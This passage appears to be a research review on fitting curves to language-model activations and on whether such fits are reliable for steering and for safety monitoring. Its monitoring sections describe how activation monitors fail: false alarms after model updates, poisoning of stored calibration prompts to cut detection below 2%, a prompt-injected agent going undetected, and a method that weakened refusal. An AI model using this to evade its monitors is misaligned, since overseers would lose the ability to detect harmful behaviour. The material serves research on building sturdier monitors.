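If the activations are rotated, most methods for fitting concept curves return the same curve rotated in the same way, because rotation preserves lengths and angles. This holds for averages, splines, neighbour graphs and ridges with round kernels. It also holds for PCA that keeps a fixed number of components, as in Wurgaft and colleagues' method, or a fixed share of the variance, as in Xu and colleagues'. It does not hold when an analyst rescales each coordinate to unit variance before fitting, or chooses the number of components by parallel analysis. It may also fail for trained autoencoders, since common training algorithms adjust each weight separately.

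### The least a paper should report

Of the following checks, only the third needs a new set of prompts.

1. The number of templates, the number of prompts per template and concept value, and the scatter around each centroid.
2. A 95% band from at least 1,000 resamples of whole templates, repeating every step of the fit, including PCA and the ordering of the knots. The paper should give its width next to the height of the arcs above their chords. For a neighbour graph, it should give the distance between routes after removing random samples.
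3. The distance between the fitted curve and a second one from a different family of prompts at the same layer and token, compared with the width of the band.
4. Refits in a neighbouring layer and with half and twice the number of components, or half and twice the bandwidth or number of neighbours. Positions in two layers are not directly comparable, so the comparison between layers should use the distances among centroids, scaled to the same average.
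5. A refit after multiplying all the activations by a random rotation. Once rotated back, the curve should match the original up to rounding error. For a trained encoder, it should differ by no more than a refit with a new random seed does.

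## Whether fitted paths are reliable enough for steering

A confidence band shows how far a fitted path may lie from the true one. Whether an error of that size changes what the model does depends on how strongly the rest of the network responds to it.

### How accurate a path has to be

Let x be the activation that a perfect path would supply and δ the error in the fitted one. If F stands for everything the network computes after that layer, then for small errors

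F(x + δ) ≈ F(x) + Jδ,

where J is the matrix of derivatives of F at x. This matrix differs between layers and tokens. On weekday arithmetic questions, Gupta and colleagues steered the token that names the starting day. About 70% of these interventions produced the intended answer in layers up to 14, and none did by layer 22, when the answer no longer depends on that token. From then on J is close to zero as far as the answer is concerned, so a badly fitted path does no harm and a perfect one does no good. What matters is therefore the downstream error as a share of the downstream effect of the intended step.

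For example, neighbouring days on a ring of radius 1 are 0.90 apart along the arc. If a fitted point lies 0.05 radii too far along the ring, it is off by 5.6% of a step. If the network is equally sensitive everywhere on the ring, the downstream error is also 5.6% of the change from one day to the next. Steering at the answer position in layer 28 is close to this case. At the weekday token in layer 2, however, Llama is 3.71 times as sensitive to movement along the ring halfway between days as at a day. If sensitivity varies as a sine wave with an average of 1, it is 0.42 at a day and 1.58 halfway between days. The table shows the effect of the same 0.05-radius error in each model.

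| Response along the ring | Downstream error at a day | Downstream error halfway between days |
|---|---|---|
| Even | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| GPT-2 XL, layer 2 | 4.8% | 6.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 2 | 2.4% | 8.8% |
| Mistral 7B, layer 2 | 1.5% | 9.7% |

In Llama, making the path as accurate halfway between days as it is at a day would take roughly ten times as many contexts. The error of an average shrinks as 1/√n, which alone would imply 3.71² ≈ 14 times as many, but interpolating between centroids averages away about a quarter of the noise variance.

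Many uses of steering don't need the intermediate points on a fitted path. To make the model answer "Friday", one can set the activation to the Friday average, and the path taken to it has no effect because the later layers receive only the final activation. The path matters when one wants to steer to a value that has no average of its own or to change the output gradually.

The formula also applies only to small errors. On a flat ring, the straight line from Tuesday to Friday reaches a distance of 0.78 radii from the arc, which is most of the way to the centre. Derivatives measured on the ring do not predict what the model does there.

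### The missing baseline

Most studies compare a curve with only one straight line. This gives the curve two advantages, because it bends and it passes through averages that the line skips. Comparing the curve with straight segments through the same averages would separate the effects of these two advantages.

On a flat weekday ring, most of the difference between a curved path and a straight line comes from passing through the averages of the days in between. A straight line deviates from the arc by at most 0.10 radii between neighbouring days, 0.38 between days two apart and 0.78 between days three apart. Straight segments joining the averages of neighbouring days never deviate by more than 0.10, so for days three apart they remove 87% of the line's largest deviation without any curvature. Curvature would account for more of the difference on a ring that turns sharply out of the plane at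 each day.

Wurgaft and colleagues already have some of the data needed to separate the two advantages. For neighbouring days, the straight line between the centroids is the same as the missing segment. These pairs make up 14 of the 42 weekday comparisons, but the paper reports only the average over all pairs. If the spline also clearly outperforms the straight line on those 14, its curvature helps. The other tasks are less informative because neighbours make up only 18% of possible month pairs, 8% of letter pairs and 2% of age pairs. Two ages chosen at random are about 31 years apart, so the line between them typically skips 30 centroids.

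The comparison by Sarfati and colleagues has a different problem. They found that a straight path widened the model's predicted distribution, while a spline through the average activations did not. They aimed the straight path at the average activation for a mean of 700 but measured the distribution where the predicted mean reached 500. If they had aimed it at the average for 500, it would have ended at the same activation as the spline. The experiment shows that stopping partway to a distant target has side effects, but a straight path to a nearer target avoids them too.

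Oozeer and colleagues made a fairer comparison in one respect, since they changed the same 64 principal components with the line and with the spline. The spline's advantage vanished, but neither path changed the model's answers enough to show which is better, as the target answer's final probability was at most 14%. They used 21 wordings of each weekday question, so much of each activation probably lay outside the 64 components, and this unchanged part may have preserved the original answer.

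The unsmoothed persona routes of Xu and colleagues are the closest match to the missing baseline. They achieve much of the gain in coherence but less of the gain in evenness. Bhalla and colleagues joined averages with straight segments and saw smooth changes without a spline. On synthetic spheres, the advantage of Raval and colleagues' method grew with curvature, but they too compared it with a single straight direction.

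Running the missing baseline would take little work. It uses the same averages and intervention code as the spline, and it doesn't require choosing boundary conditions or spacing.

### The case for a straight direction

Steering along a straight direction requires two averages, a layer and a strength. With 22 shared contexts per value, the two averages take 44 prompts, compared with 154 for a ring of seven days. The researcher also does not have to choose an order, a topology or an amount of smoothing.

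Its effect can also be easy to predict. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, asked Llama 3.1 8B whether it would say various statements, such as ones typical of a psychopathic or narcissistic persona. They showed it up to 128 example answers in character and added a steering vector of strength m. Their model of the probability p of an answer that matches the persona is

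log(p/(1 − p)) = a·m + b + γN^(1−α),

where N is the number of examples and a, b, γ and α are fitted numbers. The left side is the log-odds. Steering therefore adds the same amount to the log-odds whatever the prompt contains, much as a change in prior belief would, while the examples add evidence with diminishing returns.

When fitted to some steering strengths and tested on others, the formula predicted the model's probabilities with a correlation of 0.98, averaged over five personas. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because any S-shaped curve in roughly the right place correlates strongly when probabilities run from near 0 to near 1. On the harder test of predicting how many examples it takes before the persona's answer becomes the more likely one, the correlation was 0.97.

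The S-shape also explains the jumps that Wurgaft and colleagues saw on straight paths between days. Suppose the target answer starts at a probability of 5% and each unit of strength adds 2 to its log-odds. One unit raises the probability to 28% and two units raise it to 74%. If the log-odds of Friday over Tuesday change steadily along a line, probability shifts quickly from one day to the other, and nothing makes Wednesday likely in between. Such a jump is a problem for an ordered concept but not for a yes-or-no answer. The two papers are compatible, and Wurgaft is a lead author of both.

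If the response is linear, errors in the direction are also easy to correct, at least for the intended effect. A direction whose cosine with the true one is 0.9 has 90% of the effect per unit of length, so steering with 11% more strength restores the full effect. But the part of the vector perpendicular to the true direction is 48% as long as the part along it, and may change other behaviour.

Bigelow and colleagues found that the linear relation no longer held under very strong steering, and that the usable range was half as wide for personas built on moral nihilism as for the "dark triad" of psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism. Steering usually worked in only one or a few layers, and had no clear effect on Phi-4-mini. The formula describes averages over many prompts, and the researchers tested it almost entirely on concepts with two values.

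### Predicting when a direction will work

Steering along a straight direction sometimes fails, so it would help to know in advance which directions will work. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) compares 38 multiple-choice datasets on personas, truthfulness and safety in six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. Bhattarai and Alhanai built each steering vector from half of a dataset and used the other half to measure how much the gap between the scores of the wanted and unwanted answers grew per unit of steering strength. They then correlated this slope with properties of the activations used to build the vector.

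| Property | Correlation with steerability, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69 to 0.82 |
| Average agreement of individual pairs with the steering vector | 0.63 to 0.82 |
| Manifold capacity (how easily the two classes separate in few dimensions) | 0.47 to 0.76 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.16 to 0.39 |

The signal-to-noise ratio is

SNR = ‖μ‖² / (Tr Σ⁺ + Tr Σ⁻),

where μ is the difference between the class averages and the traces give the total variance within each class. Part of its correlation could be automatic. A longer μ raises the ratio, and unless the vectors were rescaled to equal length, it also raises the effect per unit of strength. But the average agreement of the pairs does not depend on length, and it predicts steerability almost as well.

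The ratio also shows how much data a direction needs. With n independent examples per class, the estimated direction has a cosine of about

1/√(1 + 1/(n·SNR))

with the true one. Reaching 0.9 takes 43 examples per class if the ratio is 0.1, and 426 if it is 0.01. The measured ratio is too high by about 1/n, so one should subtract that first. In artificial data with a known direction, Bhattarai and Alhanai found a rank correlation of 0.91 between the ratio and how well the vector recovered that direction.

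After controlling for the layer, the correlation for intrinsic dimension fell to 0.07. This doesn't show that curvature is unimportant. The TwoNN estimates of dimension can be badly wrong on noisy data, and even a correct estimate wouldn't distinguish a curve from a straight line, since both have dimension 1. The results are also correlational and all come from one way of building straight vectors.

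Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *MetaSteer*, trained small changes to a model's attention weights, which shift its activations differently in each context. For each of 150 concepts, they compared the average shift with the usual difference of class averages. The two agreed best for concepts that change the whole text in the same way, such as its language or output format, and less for how a discourse develops or how an argument is framed.

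Jafari and colleagues point out that when agreement is low, some other fixed direction might still work. High agreement is also limited evidence, because averaging over prompts hides any variation between them. The ranking of concepts is plausible, but it would be more convincing if the difference of averages also steered language and format better than it steered argument framing.

### Abstract traits and whole responses

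The evidence for labelled curves comes mostly from questions with single-token answers. Nobody appears to have published a labelled curve for refusal, sycophancy or persuasion, which have no agreed intermediate values at which to average activations. A curve fitted through only two averages is a straight line unless something else bends it. Raval and colleagues use a kernel to do this, and their method did better on multiple-choice questions than on open-ended answers.

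Straight directions also do poorly at steering whole responses. AxBench, a benchmark for steering toward concepts described in ordinary language, gives a score from 0 to 2 that combines how well a response expresses the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently. *Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) collects results for Gemma 2 2B, where steering with the difference of class averages scored 0.18 and asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.73. Raising the steering strength makes the concept more prominent but harms the rest of the answer.

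Jin and colleagues trained a network that takes a description of a concept and moves each token's activation in three steps, computing a new direction at each step. It scored 1.02 on concepts absent from its training, compared with 0.76 for prompting. On the larger Gemma 2 9B, its lead was only 0.02. Jin and colleagues describe the learned paths as curved and conclude that effective steering requires nonlinear interventions.

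These results are weaker evidence for curved paths than they seem. The 2B score was still 0.84 with a single step, which is straight by definition. Extra steps also add computation as well as curvature, because each one applies the network again. More importantly, the model receives only the activation at the end of the last step, so a straight line from the original activation to that endpoint would produce the same text. Unlike a fixed vector, the method's shift depends on the prompt and the token, and the curve is a way of calculating that shift.

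Jafari and colleagues' method also beat prompting on AxBench in all six models they tried, scoring 1.51 against 1.05 on Gemma 2 2B. Their prompting score is well above the one Jin and colleagues report for the same model, so the two groups' methods can't be ranked from these figures. Jafari and colleagues' method transferred to simulated bargaining games and social scenarios, where it did better than the reference method in most models. It also weakened refusal of harmful requests in some contexts. Any steering method for abstract traits therefore needs to be checked for unintended changes in behaviour.

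### Which path for which concept

For traits with two poles and no agreed middle, such as refusal, sycophancy or power-seeking, a straight direction is a sensible starting point. The signal-to-noise ratio gives an early warning that it may fail. If a fixed direction fails on whole responses, the better-supported next step is a context-dependent shift, which does not require a fitted manifold. The comparison should also include prompting, which often performs best.

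Steering toward one of a list of separate values, such as weekdays, months or letters, usually requires only the average activation for that value. The averages can be reliable enough for this even when the fitted arcs are not. A fitted path would be most fragile where nobody can say what the correct output is.

A fitted path is most useful for quantities with meaningful intermediate values, such as the mean of a list of numbers or a colour code. Straight segments through closely spaced averages are the better first choice. A spline is worth adding when averages are hard to collect and far apart, provided that it predicts the output at held-out values better than the segments do. The same applies to ages if the averages are sparse, but 91 averages leave almost nothing to interpolate.

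A list of values cannot cover all the ways personas vary, and the evidence favours paths that stay near known examples. Smoothing such a path seems worthwhile when the aim is an even transition. If the aim is only to adopt the final persona, the model can be steered directly to that persona's average activation, without a path.

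## Whether fitted paths are reliable enough for monitoring

In steering, the researcher chooses a point on the curve, whereas a monitor has to place an activation that the model produced, including noise from its context. The monitor could take two readings from a fitted curve g. The position reading is the t for which g(t) is nearest to the activation x, and it gives the concept's value, such as Wednesday. The distance reading is ‖x − g(t)‖ for that t, and a large distance might mean that the model is in an unusual state.

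Nobody appears to have tested either reading of a fitted concept curve as a monitor. The best available evidence comes from calculations, a few related probes, and studies of ordinary activation probes, which are mostly linear classifiers.

### Reading a position from one activation

The scatter in web text is 0.65 ring radii. A curve that is off by 0.05 radii raises the total error only to 0.652, so a better fit barely helps a monitor.

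The table shows how often the position reading would be closest to the wrong day, assuming the activation points exactly in its day's direction except for Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ along each axis of the ring's plane. Random guessing would be wrong 86% of the time.

| Distance from the centre, in radii | Wrong day, σ = 0.16 | Wrong day, σ = 0.46 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (on the ring) | 0.7% | 34% |
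| 0.43 | 24% | 65% |
| 0.1 | 73% | 82% |

The middle row uses the average radius that Gupta and colleagues found for prompts split evenly between two days. The reading is therefore much less reliable when the model's prediction is uncertain, and the angle alone doesn't show when this happens. The lower noise level is also hard to reach in practice, because removing the shift that all seven days share requires text that names a day, and the monitor could then read the day from the text.

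The circular probe in *Convergent Evolution* (2026) also discards a point's distance from the circle. It maps each number's embedding to two dimensions, rescales it to length one and picks the nearest of ten points on a circle, one for each last digit. After the rescaling, a point that was near the centre can't be told apart from one in the same direction that was already on the circle. The probe picked the correct digit 84% of the time for a model trained on nine-digit addition and 11% of the time for one trained on three-digit addition, where chance is 10%.

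A trained linear map can do better than choosing the nearest position on the curve because it can learn to ignore noisy directions. Modell's method includes such a map, which sends an activation to a point near the fitted curve of release years. But linear predictions shrink towards the average when they are uncertain. With an R² between 0.34 and 0.44, the predictions have only 58–67% of the true features' spread, so the predicted points cluster towards the middle, where positions are least stable.

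The results are better for character counts. Gurnee and colleagues trained probes that recover a count between 1 and 150 with a root mean square error of 5, though ringing in the curve could still cause an occasional large error. Sarfati and colleagues found that a probe for one mean works only for nearby means, which supports using a family of probes along the curve rather than a single straight one.

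An accurate position on a fitted path may still reflect a different concept. In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) fitted circles, helices and other shapes to the activations of three models doing two-digit addition and multiplication. They then removed the directions of related quantities, such as the carry when the concept was the answer's last digit, and fitted the shape again. The evidence for the shape grew in 19% of 1,330 cases. They call these shapes "owned" and the other 81% "inherited".

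The 81% is not an error rate, because their rule also counts a shape as inherited if arithmetic makes the concept a function of the removed quantities, and because owned and inherited shapes affected the output about equally often. A monitor that works in testing, where two concepts vary together, may fail in use when they no longer do.

### Reading a distance from the curve

In the earlier example, a ring of radius 1 lies in 4,096 dimensions, with independent noise of 0.1 in each. The squared distance from an ordinary activation to the ring averages 40.95, with a standard deviation of 0.9, and nearly all of it comes from directions unrelated to the weekday. Moving the activation to the centre of the ring, where it no longer indicates any day, raises the average only to 41.7. A monitor that flags large distances, with a 5% false alarm rate, would catch 21% of such activations. Measuring distance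 only in the ring's plane would catch nearly all of them, but it would miss anything unusual outside the plane.

Uneven noise makes this worse. In the prompts that paired a clock time with a day, an hour 1.5 standard deviations from the average adds about 1.8 squared radii to the distance, while moving from the ring to its centre adds at most 1 squared radius. The monitor would therefore react more to an unusual hour than to a missing weekday.

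The usual remedy is to divide the deviation in each direction by that direction's normal variation, which gives the Mahalanobis distance. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) applies a simple version to the change in activation from one layer to the next, because misbehaviour shows up most clearly in coordinates that usually vary little. This version rescales each coordinate separately, so its results depend on the choice of axes.

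*Mitigating Manifold Departure* (2026) scores an activation by its average distance to its nearest neighbours in a bank of normal activations, without fitting a shape. It sets the alarm threshold from the scores of the bank's own activations. When these are scored, none may count as its own neighbour, or the threshold will be too low.

*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such distances detect harmful content. For each of six models, the researchers fitted anomaly detectors to about 206,000 safe examples and compared them with a linear probe trained on both safe and unsafe examples. AUROC is the probability that a random harmful example scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

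| Method | AUROC across the six models | Harmful examples caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe trained on unsafe examples | 0.97–0.99 | 88–96% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.76–0.91 | 26–64% |
| Best anomaly detector for each model | 0.79–0.94 | 36–73% |

The comparison favours the probe, which might miss a kind of harm absent from its training. But anomaly detectors also give high scores to unfamiliar harmless text. When Chen, Kur and colleagues added two new harmless datasets, the AUROC of one of their detectors fell as low as 0.27, so harmless examples usually scored higher than harmful ones. Adjusting the scores with 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the new harmless data raised the AUROC to at least 0.96 for every model. Distance from a weekday curve would probably do worse than these detectors, because the curve describes only a small part of what normally varies.

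### Rounding errors and model updates

A monitor also has to keep working when the system running it changes. Computers round numbers differently depending on the number format and on how many prompts they process at once. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, trained 768 probes for sentiment and spam on three models and ran them under different settings. At the end of the prompt, only 0.076% of the probes' classifications changed. By the twentieth generated token, 2.8% changed, mostly because rounding had led the model to write different text. Where the text differed, 12.9% of classifications changed, compared with 0.15% where it matched.

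Rounding differences would probably affect a curve somewhat more than a straight probe. In a common 16-bit format, changing the batch size moved activations by about 1% of their length. If an activation is ten ring radii long, that is 0.1 radii, which turns a point on the ring by at most 6° but can turn a point 0.1 radii from the centre by up to 90°. A position on the curve also has many boundaries between values, while a yes-or-no probe has only one. The same rounding changed 2.1% of the model's first tokens, which are chosen from many options, but only 0.14% of probe verdicts. Monitors based on nearest neighbours are also more sensitive, since about 5% of an activation's ten nearest neighbours changed.

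Replacing the model is a bigger disturbance. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set linear probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then swapped in an updated model without changing the probes or their thresholds. Across 18 comparisons, the false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten and fell by more than half in one. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%, while the AUROC fell by only 0.006. In the comparison where false alarms fell by more than half, the share of harmful prompts caught also fell, from 74% to 37%. A small neural-network probe failed in the same way, so using a nonlinear fit does not solve the problem.

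Straight probes can be repaired simply by resetting the threshold, because the update mostly shifts and stretches the scores. Resetting it on 1,000 stored harmless prompts brought the false-alarm rate back to its target. But the stored prompts need protection. When Shire and Kim replaced ten of them with harmful prompts that scored high, the repaired probe caught less than 2% of harmful prompts.

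A curve would be affected considerably more. Suppose an update moves every activation by half a radius in the plane of the ring. The monitor then misreads a day at right angles to this shift by 27°, just over half the spacing between days, so it reports the neighbouring day. It still reads the day in line with the shift correctly, and it misreads days on opposite sides in opposite directions. The researcher can't correct these errors by changing the threshold and has to estimate the centroids again.

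The distance reading is the most fragile. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral 7B on three datasets and measured how far the average harmless activation moved, dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation. The shifts were 16 to 59 units long but almost perpendicular to the probe's direction, so they had little effect on the probe's reading, whereas a distance measured in the full layer would include the whole shift. If the coordinates were independent, even the shortest shift would raise a distance alarm's false alarm rate from 1% to about 70% of harmless prompts. The effect would be smaller if the coordinates were correlated.

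### From a score to an alarm, and from one model to another

A probe that ranks examples well may still not work as an alarm. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, monitored a Qwen2.5-7B agent whose tools sometimes returned text with malicious instructions. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92 on individual attempts. Each test case consisted of ten attempts. With its threshold set to allow false alarms in 5% of cases, the probe detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out an attack. Two related monitors set for a 10% false-alarm rate had actual rates of 19% and 20%.

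A monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate per check has about a 40% chance of raising at least one false alarm over ten independent checks. Showing with 95% confidence that the per-check rate is at most 5% takes at least 59 independent harmless cases, even if none of them triggers an alarm, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. Showing that the rate is at most 1% takes at least 299.

Limiting false alarms to 5% is harder on a curve if the noise varies along it, because a single threshold could then produce most of its false alarms at a few values. Guaranteeing the limit separately for each value would take 413 harmless cases for seven weekdays and 5,369 for 91 ages.

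Moving a monitor from one model to another would save work. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) describes each activation by its angles to those of 300 or 600 fixed example texts, called anchors. This gives every model the same coordinates, so a probe trained on one can run on another without new labels. Averaged within each type of task, the transferred probes kept 85–99% of the AUROC above chance. But a transferred probe for correct mathematical answers scored only 0.52 on GPT-OSS-20B, while a probe trained on that model reached 0.79.

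A curve would probably transfer less well. A straight probe needs one direction to match between the two models, while a position reading needs the ring's plane and centre to match, and a distance reading also needs its scale to match. The order of the days might transfer, since Karkada and colleagues trace it to the statistics of text that models share. The angles also combine all layers, which would dilute a ring found in only some of them.

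### Directions along and across the manifold

Monitoring an activation's distance from the curve assumes that leaving the curve is a sign of trouble. In *How to Track Your Tangent Space*, Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026) studied what lies along and across the manifold of all the activations a model normally produces. At any point on this manifold, the tangent space contains the directions along it, and the normal space contains the directions perpendicular to it.

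If a concept is a straight direction whose strength can vary, strengthening it gives another typical activation, so its contribution to the activation lies along the manifold. For a concept represented as a circle centred at zero, the contribution is the line from the centre to a point on the circle, which is perpendicular to the circle. Splitting an activation into parts tangent and perpendicular to the manifold should therefore separate straight concepts from curved ones.

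Separating the tangent part from the normal part worked in a 16-dimensional network trained both to add numbers modulo 53 and to reproduce a list of eight values. With only the tangent part, the network still reproduced the list but its addition fell to chance, while with only the normal part it could still add but reproduced the list less accurately. The separation was nearly perfect when Mackey and colleagues calculated the tangent space by following small changes in the input through the network. Estimating the tangent space from neighbouring activations was much noisier, and they warn that this would require a prohibitively large sample in high dimensions.

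In language models, the split between the tangent and normal parts of an activation was less clean. The test used the Jacobian lens, which estimates the tokens an activation will promote by multiplying it by the average derivative of the final layer. Keeping only the tangent part usually made this readout as good or better, but on arithmetic it made the readout worse in Llama 3.2 3B and OLMo 2 7B. In OLMo, the normal part alone did better than the whole activation, so normal directions can carry ordinary information.

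They also proved that the average derivative can change almost freely without changing what the model does on normal inputs. To demonstrate this, they modified Llama so that "toaster" replaced "banana" at the top of the lens's readout for one sentence, while the most likely continuation stayed the same. This attack does not apply to position and distance readings, which use the activation itself, but it would apply to a monitor that used derivatives to decide which directions matter.

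A change in the hour moves an activation away from the weekday curve but keeps it on the manifold of normal activations. Distance from one concept's curve therefore can't distinguish an abnormal state from a normal change in another concept.

### Validation before use

1. Train a linear probe on the same labelled activations, with a sine and a cosine as targets if the concept is cyclic. Use the curve only if it gives smaller errors on new prompts.
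2. Measure the position error separately for each value and each distance from the centre, and choose a radius below which the monitor reports no value.
3. Test prompts in which related concepts vary independently, such as every weekday with every hour.
4. Test the distance reading on unfamiliar harmless text as well as on the states it should detect, with distances inside and outside the curve's own dimensions reported separately.
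5. Set the threshold on enough independent harmless cases, counting a whole conversation or task as one case if one alarm would interrupt it. Then measure false alarms and detections on new cases.
6. Run the same prompts under every number format and batch size in use, and report how many individual readings change.
7. After each model update, recalculate the centroids, curve and threshold from protected stored prompts, and repeat the tests of detection.
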